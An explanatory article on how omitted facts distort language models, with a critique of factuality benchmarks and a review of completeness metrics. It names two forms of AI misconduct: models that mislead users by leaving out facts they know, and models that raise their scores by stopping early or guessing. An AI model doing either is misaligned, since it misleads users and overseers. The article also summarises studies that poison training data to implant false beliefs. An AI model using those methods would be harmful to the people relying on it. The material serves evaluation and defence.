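# Detecting and correcting omissions in what language models know

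## How leaving facts out differs from stating falsehoods

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It learns facts from its training text, and can be misled both by false statements in that text and by the absence of true ones. An omission-based distortion is a wrong or one-sided belief or impression that comes from missing true facts rather than from false statements. It can arise in the model, when the training text lacked the facts, or in a reader, when the model has the facts but leaves them out of its answer. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, give two examples of answers that can mislead a reader in this way. One makes only accurate claims but skips more important facts, and the other presents one side of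 conflicting evidence without mentioning the conflict. They argue that such gaps can do as much harm as errors in sensitive fields.

### What a model knows and what it believes

During pretraining, a model learns to predict tokens across an enormous collection of text, called the corpus. The training procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve the predictions. Post-training then uses sample conversations and judgments of answer quality to shape the model's manner, what it refuses and what it tends to mention. A finished model can also draw on text outside its weights, either in the user's prompt or in documents that a search system fetches (called retrieval) and places beside the question. Parametric knowledge is what the model can produce from its weights alone.

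A model's parametric knowledge and its context sometimes disagree. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt saying that the capital of France is London, and cites earlier work in which models often kept to the memorized fact. But context can also influence answers. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one-sided arguments in a prompt steered models toward the side argued on contested yes-or-no questions. A gap in parametric knowledge therefore matters even for a model with a search tool, and a one-sided set of retrieved documents can shift an answer by itself.

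Saying that a model "believes" something needs a definition. The simplest is comparative. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, pair a true answer y⁺ with a plausible false one y⁻ to the same question x and compute

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x),

where p is the probability the model assigns to each answer. If ΔLL is positive, the model prefers the truth. Asked what rubber object hockey players hit, a model with a positive score gives "puck" a higher probability than "ball".

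A model's preference between two strings may be shallow, so Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used stricter tests in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted false claims in a model, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then checked whether the model applied the claim in related tasks (writing code for a smart oven, estimating a bakery's maintenance budget), whether it kept the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. These tests can disagree: a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is difficult at best to establish what a model believes internally, and that for current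 models the question may have no determinate answer. "Belief" is best taken as shorthand for which of several competing statements a model prefers, and what it asserts and acts on.

Omissions can go undetected under the comparative definition, because someone must first write down the rival statements and will not think to include a fact they have never heard of.

### Four points at which a fact can go missing

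A fact may never enter the corpus, because nobody published it or because developers didn't collect it. Developers may also collect a fact but filter it out before training, along with spam and duplicates. A model may encode a fact in its weights but fail to recall it when a user asks. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and identified this failure of recall as the main bottleneck for factual accuracy. Or a model may be able to recall a fact but leave it out of its answers because of later training or instructions.

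In all four cases, the user sees an answer without the fact, but the remedies have little in common. Adding new text can supply a fact that the developers never collected, but it doesn't help when the model already has the fact and withholds it.

### A worked example: ten drug trials

Suppose a drug has been through ten trials. Four had favorable results and six did not, so 40% of the evidence is favorable. Now suppose half the reports disappear before a model trains on them.

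| Reports removed | Favorable left | Unfavorable left | Favorable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Five at random (expected) | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Three unfavorable | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Five unfavorable | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Removing facts at random loses information but on average doesn't change the balance of evidence. Selective removal, in which a fact's chance of being dropped depends on its content, can change that balance even though every remaining sentence is true. If four of a drug's ten trials were favorable, dropping five of the six unfavorable reports makes a drug that mostly failed look like one that mostly worked. With only ten trials, random removal can produce the same result. Of the 252 ways to keep five reports out of ten, six keep all four favorable ones, a chance of about 2.4%. In a large body of evidence, random removal is extremely unlikely to distort the balance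 that much.

Let p be the favorable share before removal, s1 the share of favorable evidence kept and s0 the share of unfavorable evidence kept. The favorable share afterwards is

p' = p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0).

In the last row of the table, p = 0.4, s1 = 1 and s0 = 1/6, which gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. When s1 and s0 are equal, they cancel, and p' = p. The formula is easier to read in odds. Removal multiplies the odds of favorable to unfavorable evidence by s1/s0, which is 6 here, so 4:6 becomes 4:1. The change depends only on this ratio and not on the total amount of text removed, so a filter that discards 90% of a corpus evenly changes the balance less than one that discards a few percent, all from one side.

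Statisticians make a similar distinction about gaps in data sets. *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* describes the three mechanisms that Donald Rubin defined. Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap is unrelated to any variable, as in the random removal described above. Despite the name, data are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst can still observe. For example, if a filter drops half of all trial reports in Korean, whatever their results, an analyst who knows about it can count each surviving Korean report twice. Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing values themselves, even after allowing for everything observed, as when someone removes trials because their results were unfavorable. Standard techniques handle the first two mechanisms well.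 For data missing not at random, the analyst has to model the process that caused the gaps in each case, and nobody can identify that process from the surviving data alone.

The formula can be applied to antidepressant trials. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they mean to use for approval, so the agency's files include trials that journals never published. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) covers 105 of these trials, of which the FDA considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others. With p = 53/105, s1 = 52/53 and s0 = 25/52, the formula gives 52/77, so 68% of the published trials were positive, compared with about half of all 105.

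The published articles also reported results selectively. Ten of the 25 negative trials appeared positive because their authors left out unfavorable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one, so 62 of the 77 published trials (81%) appeared positive. Only four of the 77 articles stated unambiguously that the drug had not beaten the placebo. Positive trials were also cited about three times as often as negative ones. The problem is smaller for newer drugs. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that journals overstated the average effect of these drugs by 0.05 on a standardized scale, half the figure for older drugs. Even so, journals faithfully reported all 15 positive trials of the newer drugs but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. A model that learned about these drugs from journal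 articles would learn the same imbalance, even if no one had altered its corpus.

### From a lopsided corpus to a lopsided model

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates how idealized learners respond to selectively shared evidence, using the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking as its model. Simulated scientists test a new action that succeeds slightly more than half the time against a familiar one that succeeds exactly half the time. Simulated policy makers start out skeptical of the new action and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who forwards only genuine results that favor the worse action. Under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became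 nearly certain that the worse action was better. Listening to more scientists protected the policy makers. The simulation shows that genuine evidence and a sound updating rule are not enough when someone else selects the evidence. However, the propagandist has one advantage over plain deletion, because a policy maker can receive a forwarded result twice and count it twice.

Evidence about language models, which do not apply Bayes' rule to trial reports, is more indirect. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo through six stages of training and found that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. Removing only some mentions of a fact can therefore still affect recall. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stance of training documents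 on a range of policy issues with the stance of the resulting OLMo 3 models. The correlation was 0.91 after pretraining and 0.96 after fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. These correlations are strikingly high, but they come from one family of models and do not establish cause.

Krestnikov (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that came with both correct solutions and solutions from a consistent false rule. When the two were equally common, the models showed no preference for the correct ones in almost every set-up. When 60% of the solutions were false, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, they preferred it in 90%. Scattered, unpredictable errors were slightly less likely to be preferred. At equal frequency, a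 model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability against such errors.

By the selection formula, deleting a third of the correct solutions from an evenly split corpus produces the 40/60 mix, and deleting three quarters produces the 20/80 mix. Krestnikov set these proportions directly rather than by deletion, the corpora contained falsehoods, and the models were much smaller than commercial ones. It is still fair to infer that omission could have a similar effect. If frequency decides between two coherent accounts, removing some of the text that supports one should favor the other, and selective removal tends to leave a coherent account behind.

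### Why an inserted falsehood is easier to trace

When a model's error comes from text that exists, an investigator can vary the amount of that text and measure the effect, as *Layer of Truth* does. Churina and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on passages about 52 well-established facts, written in styles that included news, forum posts and encyclopedias. A set fraction of the passages gave the false answer. With 10% false passages the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases, with 50% in 27–33%, and with 90% or more in over 55%. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure for the whole range from 50% upward, which overstates the effect at 50%.) The share of ambiguous answers barely changed, so the models had mostly switched from one answer to the other rather than become unsure.

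Because the researchers knew the false text, they could follow its effect closely. They varied the amount of it, compared the results with models that had continued training on clean passages, and located the training step at which an answer flipped. They also copied internal activity from a clean model into a poisoned one, which restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases. The training text contained only passages about the chosen facts, far more concentrated than any real update, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial models, but the method carries over better. Somebody who suspects that a model has learned "ball" for "puck" can search the corpus for sentences that call it a ball, delete them and train again. Filters built to catch spam and abuse miss plausible falsehoods, but anyone who later knows what to look for can still find them in the corpus.

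A removed document leaves no text to find. An investigator who knows the missing fact can search for it, but *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that in modern corpora the prevalence of any specific fact is hard to estimate, even with full access to the data. The study used invented facts for that reason. A fact can be worded in many ways, so a search that returns nothing may have missed a paraphrase. Even when the fact is truly absent, the search can't show whether a filter dropped the document or nobody ever wrote it.

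An omission shows up when a source is compared with a second record that still contains the missing facts. De Vries and colleagues could name the 27 unpublished negative trials because the FDA had a list. For psychotherapy, where no comparable register existed, they had to rely on statistical signs that the literature held too many positive findings, and on a follow-up of 55 government-funded trials, 13 of which had never been published. For language models, the counterpart of the FDA's list is a reference set, a list of facts compiled independently of the model that people can use to check its answers.

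### Omissions that do not distort

Most omissions are harmless, and many are necessary, since a three-paragraph answer leaves out nearly everything true about its subject. Dejl and colleagues accept that it is practically impossible to define every fact a response should contain, and they score responses only against a chosen collection of texts. Two of their three methods then rate each item from those texts for relevance to the user's question and drop those below a threshold. Whether a missing fact counts therefore depends on the question. An answer about whether a drug works can safely leave out the investigators' names, but not five failed trials.

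OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, it bars a model from steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives, so an answer about climate policy should include both economic and environmental arguments. Applying this rule requires someone to decide which perspectives are "key".

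Developers also remove some facts on purpose. They may filter out instructions for making dangerous weapons, or private details such as home addresses. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* notes that attackers can get models to reveal sensitive information from their parameters, so developers have reason not to rely on the model's discretion alone. Such removal is selective because it depends on what the text says. It usually produces ignorance rather than false belief, since a user who asks for a home address gets no answer and draws no wrong conclusion. But state censors can mislead people by using the same filters to leave only one account of an event. A well-intentioned filter can mislead too. If a safety filter for hazardous chemistry also removed reports of industrial accidents, the model would have too favorable a view of how safely chemical plants run.

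## Why factuality benchmarks miss omissions

Developers and outside researchers measure a model's factual accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of these rules penalize false statements. But a model that learned about the drug in the ten-trial example from four favorable reports and one unfavorable one can give a badly misleading account of it without saying anything false.

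### How the main tests score an answer

Early work concentrated on popular errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin and colleagues called false answers that models learn by imitating human text "imitative falsehoods". The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Any answer that asserted nothing false counted as truthful, so a model that always replied "No comment" would have had a perfect score. Lin and colleagues therefore rated informativeness separately, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

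Each question in a short-answer test covers one fact. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second language model compares each response with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The overall F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

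Longer answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single grade describes them poorly. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked every one against a trusted source. The score of an answer y is

f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y).

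Factual precision is the fraction of claims in a response that a source supports. A model's score is its average precision over the prompts it answers, and prompts it declines don't count. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 71%.

All three tests have successors. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes TruthfulQA as saturated, meaning that modern models score too high for the results to separate them, and reduces SimpleQA to 1,000 cleaner questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of these correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and deducts a point for each wrong answer.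 Claude Fable 5 had the top score on this test when the model was released in 2026, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 divides answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and abstained. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of the claim-by-claim checking method.

### Precision covers only the claims an answer makes

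Suppose a user asks what trials have found about the drug, and the model describes four favorable trials and one unfavorable one. All five claims are true, so the answer's precision is 5/5. Its completeness is 5/10 against a reference set of all ten trials. A reader would conclude that the drug succeeded in 80% of its trials, when the true figure is 40%.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not penalize a model for giving fewer facts. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that covers how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. The biography has high precision even though it omits the most important step in the story.

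Their results also show that models with similar precision can differ widely in how many correct facts they give. The open models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies contained 17 atomic facts on average and Vicuna's 46, so a typical Vicuna biography had roughly 18 supported facts to Alpaca's 7. For this reason, Min and colleagues recommend publishing the average number of facts and the share of refusals beside the score. They also found that claims near the end of an answer were less accurate than those near the beginning, so a model could often raise its precision by stopping early.

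Precision also weights every claim equally, and *OpenFActScore* keeps this assumption. If the model replaced the one unfavorable trial in its answer with a true remark about the color of the tablets, the answer would still score 5/5.

TruthfulQA's informativeness rating solves the narrower problem of separating "No comment" from a real answer. To count as informative, an answer only has to reduce the uncertainty raised by the question. "Four trials found that the drug works" does that and is true, so it would be rated both informative and truthful.

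Researchers have known about this gap for years, but most work on long answers still measures precision, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark, GAMUT, instead compares answers with a list of facts that a good answer should contain, as do *VeriFact* (2025) and *Beyond Precision* (2026).

### Why counting true claims does not fix the problem

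An earlier remedy avoided the need for such a list, which can rarely be exhaustive. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, researchers instead chose a number K, the number of true claims they thought a user would want, and gave credit up to that number. If an answer contains S true claims, its score is

R_K = min(S/K, 1).

They then combined R_K with precision, P, in a single figure, the harmonic mean

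F1@K = 2·P·R_K / (P + R_K).

This penalizes very short answers. "No comment" has S = 0 and scores zero, and with K = 5 an answer that names one trial gets R_K = 0.2. But the misleading answer about the drug contains five true claims, so it scores 1 on both R_K and F1@K.

The table compares that answer with three others.

| Answer | Precision | R_K, K = 5 | R_K, K = 10 | Completeness | Apparent success rate |
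|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four favorable trials, one unfavorable | 5/5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5/10 | 80% |
| Two favorable trials, three unfavorable | 5/5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5/10 | 40% |
| Four favorable, one unfavorable, and the names of five investigators | 10/10 | 1 | 1 | 5/10 | 80% |
| All ten trials | 10/10 | 1 | 1 | 10/10 | 40% |

Raising K to 10 lowers the misleading answer's score to 0.5, but the model can regain full marks by adding five investigators' names, which are true but irrelevant to whether the drug works. A larger K also lowers the score of the balanced answer in the second row by the same amount, because any five of the ten trials give S = 5 and therefore the same R_K, whatever K is. A count of true claims doesn't show which claims were made, so it can't identify the missing ones. Dejl and colleagues raise this objection and add that a suitable K is hard to choose.

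Completeness has the same value in the first three rows, so the percentage alone doesn't separate the misleading answer from the balanced one either. But a grader has to compare the answer with a list to compute it, and can then see what is missing: five failed trials in the first row, and two successes and three failures in the second. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* similarly avoids having to choose K by giving the model a list of claims to include, setting K to the length of the list, and counting only claims that are on it. The formula then measures completeness.

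### Most questions accept one answer

Wei and colleagues required every SimpleQA question to have a single, indisputable answer. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so they had to ask which city or which company. The answers also had to stay the same over time. These rules make grading easy and reliable. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with the grading model on only two.

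The same rules exclude most questions on which an omission would matter. They rule out asking whether a drug works, because that question has no short, indisputable answer. They allow asking what year the drug's first trial began, but a model trained without any unfavorable reports on the drug could get that right. Jackson and colleagues likewise require a short, exact answer such as a date, name or number, and remove questions that remain ambiguous.

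Benchmark designers also drop questions when sources disagree. Haas and colleagues removed or corrected questions whose sources pointed to different answers, which reduced their set from 1,218 to 1,117, and then removed 44 more whose sources gave conflicting numbers. Many such conflicts are trivial, such as the one Wei and colleagues found over the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and leaving them out does little harm. But removing every question with conflicting sources also removes topics on which the evidence is divided, where a model can mislead people by presenting one side. Claim-by-claim checking has a similar restriction. Min and colleagues assume that the trusted source does not contradict itself, and warn that their method is unsuitable for debatable facts and may be unsuitable for text that involves deliberate or implicit deception.

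Graders also disregard most of a model's response to a short-answer question. Haas and colleagues instruct their grading model to consider only the direct answer and ignore any additional information that doesn't contradict it. If a model correctly gives the year of the drug's first trial and then adds a one-sided paragraph about the results, the paragraph has no effect on the grade. Wei and colleagues say it is an open question whether models that are better at short answers are also better at long, factual ones.

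One of the four benchmarks in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) departs from this format. It uses questions about images, and human annotators list the essential facts for each answer. A response passes only if it covers enough of those facts (the cutoff is half) and contradicts nothing. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of its responses, compared with 58% for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 avoided contradictions in 65%, compared with 57% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a test that checked only for false statements would have ranked GPT-5.1 higher.

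### Test questions and training data share sources

A benchmark can reveal a gap in a model's training data only if the question writers had access to the missing fact. They often work from the same material as the developers. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. In the part of their leaderboard that tests parametric knowledge, Cheng and colleagues require every answer to appear in Wikipedia. They chose it because developers are widely assumed to train on it, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a failure of recall than a fact the model never saw. This suits a test of recall, but it excludes facts that are likely to be missing from the corpus.

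Other selection rules have similar effects. Haas and colleagues note that each SimpleQA question has reference pages from at least two people, and Wei and colleagues kept only questions whose pages came from at least two different websites. This guards against errors but also excludes any fact that only one site has published. Wei and colleagues also had their question writers try each question on OpenAI models and keep it only if at least one of four responses was incorrect. If all four responses had been "I don't know", the question would have been dropped. The procedure therefore favored facts that models get wrong over facts for which they give no answer.

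SimpleQA Verified is the clearest case. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages for training, and Anthropic says in its system card that its crawler follows these instructions. Haas and colleagues removed every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that had opted out this way with Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which cut the set by 30.4%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. They say they did this to respect the publishers' choices, and because SimpleQA's questions cover obscure matters that may appear on very few sites. Removing these questions is defensible in a test of how well models recall what they have read, because a model can't recall a page that its developer agreed not to collect. But it seriously limits the benchmark's use for detecting omissions, because the missing pages would be most likely to affect answers to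 questions like these.

It is less clear how much the removal concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% before the removal and 55.0% after, which implies it got roughly 53% of the 809 questions that Haas and colleagues dropped. The facts on opted-out sites were therefore barely harder for that model than the rest. Other sites may have carried the same facts, as SimpleQA's two-website rule makes likely, or Google may have collected the pages before their owners opted out. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single model's average, which could also hide larger gaps on particular subjects. Training similar models with and without the opted-out sites would be a more direct test.

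A shared gap can also make a complete answer score worse than a selective one in claim-by-claim checking. Min and colleagues count a claim as correct only if the trusted source supports it. They examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, and in seven the problem was typically that Wikipedia didn't mention something it would be expected to include. Absence from Wikipedia is usually a fair reason to doubt a claim about a film star's career. But suppose the trusted source on the drug contains only the five surviving reports. Then an answer that accurately describes all ten trials has a precision of 5/10, while an answer that describes only the surviving five has a precision of 5/5.

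### What short-answer tests can catch

A short-answer test can catch an omission when it happens to ask for the missing fact. If a question asks how many of the drug's ten trials failed, a model that has seen only one failure will probably answer "one", and the grader will mark it wrong. Graders can also catch an incomplete list. Under the grading instructions that Haas and colleagues use, "Malia" alone is an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, because it leaves out Sasha.

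Unanswered questions also count against a model on these tests, because the number of questions is fixed. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 was correct on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, and GPT-5 on 53.8%. But Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 94.6%, so they correctly answered 19.2% and 50.9% of all the questions. Claim-by-claim precision would not have shown this difference.

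The reply holds for facts that somebody thought to ask about, but not for facts that the question writers had never heard of or excluded because sources disagreed. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or failed to recall it. A correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence that the model would mention the fact unprompted. A model might answer "six" when a user asks how many trials failed, yet describe only the successes when a user asks whether the drug works.

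It also makes sense to penalize falsehood more heavily than silence, because this discourages models from inventing answers. Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score doesn't reliably discourage guessing. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, its F-score is F = 2C/(N + A), and one more attempt raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds F/2. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% on SimpleQA, so any guess with better than a 19% chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

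Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, an attempt scores q − p(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is greater than p/(1 + p). With p = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Jackson and colleagues use p = 1, which makes the threshold 50%.

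This rule protects users from invented facts and encourages models to say when they don't know something. Someone who reads "I don't know how many trials failed" knows to look elsewhere. But the rule applies to whole questions and has no effect on what a model leaves out of an answer it does give. A fluent account of four successful trials, for example, doesn't warn readers to look elsewhere for failures. The rule can also reward a model for telling people very little. Jackson and colleagues calculate that a model that declined every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested, because only three scored above zero. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

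A net score can also hide changes in how much a model tells its users. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, yet the two models' net accuracy scores differed by less than the margin of error. Even a separate count of abstentions doesn't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that knows it but declines to state it.

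## Scoring an answer for completeness

An answer's completeness is the share of the facts in a reference set that the answer states. To measure it, a grader looks for each reference fact in the answer, which is the reverse of claim-by-claim checking.

### From a reference set to a list of gaps

A full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a reference set, such as the reports of all ten trials in the drug example.
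2. Split it into single facts. "Trials 3 and 8 both failed" becomes two facts, so an answer that mentions only one of them gets half the credit.
3. Drop facts that don't help answer the question, such as the investigators' names.
4. Weight the remaining facts by importance, or count them equally.
5. Look for each fact in the answer, allowing for different wording.
6. List the facts that the answer doesn't contain.

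Dejl and colleagues call the set of covered facts A_in and the set of missing facts A_out, and compute

S = |A_in| / (|A_in| + |A_out|),

where the bars stand for the number of facts in a set. An answer that describes five of the ten trials scores 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5. The list of missing facts is often more useful than the score. It tells a reader which five trials to look up, and a developer can give it to the model and ask for a revised answer.

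### Three automatic methods

Dejl and colleagues built three versions of this procedure, each with a language model as the grader.

The first compares statements by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The grading model breaks the answer and the reference texts into short statements and rewrites each to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It discards reference statements with little relevance to the user's question, then compares the rest in pairs to see whether one entails the other. The results form a graph, with statements as points and entailments as arrows. Statements that entail each other count as one. A reference statement counts as covered if a chain of arrows leads to it from a statement in the answer. For example, "Trial 7 failed in 2015" entails "Trial 7 failed", so an answer with the first statement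 covers the second, but not the other way round. The graph also gives the shortest list of additions that would complete the answer, because adding a specific fact supplies everything it entails.

This method takes a lot of compute. With R statements in the answer and C facts in the reference texts, the model has to judge 2RC + C(C − 1) relations. That is 190 judgments for 5 statements and 10 facts, and 13,900 for 20 statements and 100 facts.

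The question-and-answer method needs far fewer comparisons. The grading model writes questions about the content of the answer under test and the reference texts, such as "What was the result of trial 7?", and removes duplicates and irrelevant questions. It then replies to each question separately from the answer under test and from each reference text, and compares only replies to the same question. If a trial report yields "it failed" and the answer under test yields nothing, the answer under test is missing that fact.

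The direct method puts the user's question, the reference texts and the answer into a single prompt and asks the grading model to list the covered and missing facts. It costs the least to run but gives a person less to inspect when the result looks wrong.

### How well the methods work

To test the methods on answers with known gaps, Dejl and colleagues used two datasets, WikiContradict and ConflictBank. Both contain background texts that contradict each other, along with answers that each reflect a known part of those texts. This limits what each answer's completeness score could be, though it doesn't give an exact value. Dejl and colleagues ran every method with five open-weight models as graders and measured how often the scores were consistent with those limits.

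The direct method had the best average result, 0.85 with Llama 4 as the grader. The question-and-answer method reached 0.81 with gpt-oss-20b, and the entailment method did worse than both with every grader. A manual check of 50 WikiContradict results produced the same ranking. The lists of covered and missing facts were fully correct in 88% of cases for the direct method, 66% for the question-and-answer method, and 48% for the entailment method. The entailment method judges each pair of statements without the surrounding text, which probably explains many of its mistakes. In both the entailment and question-and-answer methods, an error in one stage can also affect the next.

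The direct method depended more on the choice of grader. Its average results had a standard deviation of 0.044 across the five models, compared with 0.009 for the question-and-answer method. With three of the five, it did worse than the question-and-answer method on ConflictBank, which has long background texts. Dejl and colleagues read some of these cases and found that the direct method sometimes failed to match a fact in the answer to the same fact worded differently in the source.

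Scores from different methods aren't comparable. Dejl and colleagues also graded answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum. The answers from gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.83 with the direct method and 0.71 with the question-and-answer method, probably because the second method's questions covered more of the small details in the sources.

*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) takes each reference fact and shortlists the statements in the answer most likely to match it, first by shared words and then by similarity of meaning. A model then decides whether any of the shortlisted statements, alone or together, entails the fact. Word matching alone would miss an answer that calls Federico Fellini "Il Maestro", and would accept "Bergman Jr." as a mention of Ingmar Bergman. On questions with an average of 13 correct answers, LongRecall with Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.86, compared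 with 0.52 when the same model received everything in one prompt. (F1 penalizes both missed and false matches, and 1 is perfect.) On questions with an average of 108 correct answers, the scores were 0.80 and 0.36. With one prompt, the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and its reference lists were long. Together with the ConflictBank results, this suggests using the direct method for short reference lists and checking facts one at a time for long ones.

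Graders also have to decide how close a match must be. One answer in the LongRecall tests described where the town of Pittston is but left out Luzerne County, which the reference included. The human annotators accepted it as a match, but the models rejected it. A standard that is too loose can hide real differences. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared 1,413 answers to matched tasks in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. Almost none left out critical information entirely, in any language. But two of the three models gave wrong or insufficient critical information more often when they answered in Bengali. A check only for whether each item appeared would have missed this difference.

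### Weighting facts by importance

Counting facts equally gives a minor side effect the same weight as a failed trial. *Beyond Precision* instead has a model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, add up to the fact's weight w. The weighted score is

S_w = (total w of the covered facts) / (total w of all the facts).

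An answer that covers one fact weighted 2 and misses two facts weighted 0.5 each scores 2/3. It would score 1/3 if all facts counted equally. The six models in the study covered the few most important facts better than the full set.

The ratings can be unstable. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes that AI systems write from recorded medical consultations. Two leading models graded the importance of the same details, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models given written grading criteria reached 0.66, but they were a different pair and graded more items, so the criteria may not account for the whole improvement.

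Weights can also hide the bias that a completeness score should reveal. Suppose a grading model was trained on the same lopsided literature about the drug and gives each favorable trial a weight of 2 and each unfavorable trial a weight of 1. The misleading answer, with four favorable trials and one unfavorable one, then scores 9/14, or 0.64, which is higher than the 7/14, or 0.50, for a balanced answer with two favorable trials and three unfavorable ones.

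### GAMUT's structured checklists

A plain list of required facts doesn't work well for scoring questions that have many acceptable answers. If a user asks which dishes contain an ingredient, a good answer names several, but it doesn't matter which. Chen and colleagues at Meta designed the GAMUT benchmark for such questions. Its 1,813 questions are ones a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as what a dish is and how to make it. The rubric, which describes a good answer, can contain five types of item.

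| Item type | What a complete answer needs |
|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact, such as the name of the dish |
| Strict list | Every member, such as all the core ingredients |
| Flexible list | Enough members, but no particular one |
| Process | The steps, in the right order |
| Relationship | A connection or contrast between two things |

Each item also belongs to one of three tiers of importance: Answer-Critical, Valuable or Context. A list or process can have an extra item, called a meta-insight, for a pattern that no single member shows.

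Language models grade short, separate checks more consistently than complicated structures, so fixed rules turn each rubric into a checklist. A strict list becomes one check per member. A flexible list of seven dishes in the top tier becomes one Answer-Critical check that the answer mentions at least two of them, plus a Valuable check for each dish. A process becomes one check for each step and at least one for their order. The average question has about 15 checks.

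The grading model marks each check as met, partially met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, O and C are the numbers of checks with each mark, the score for a tier is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + O + 2C).

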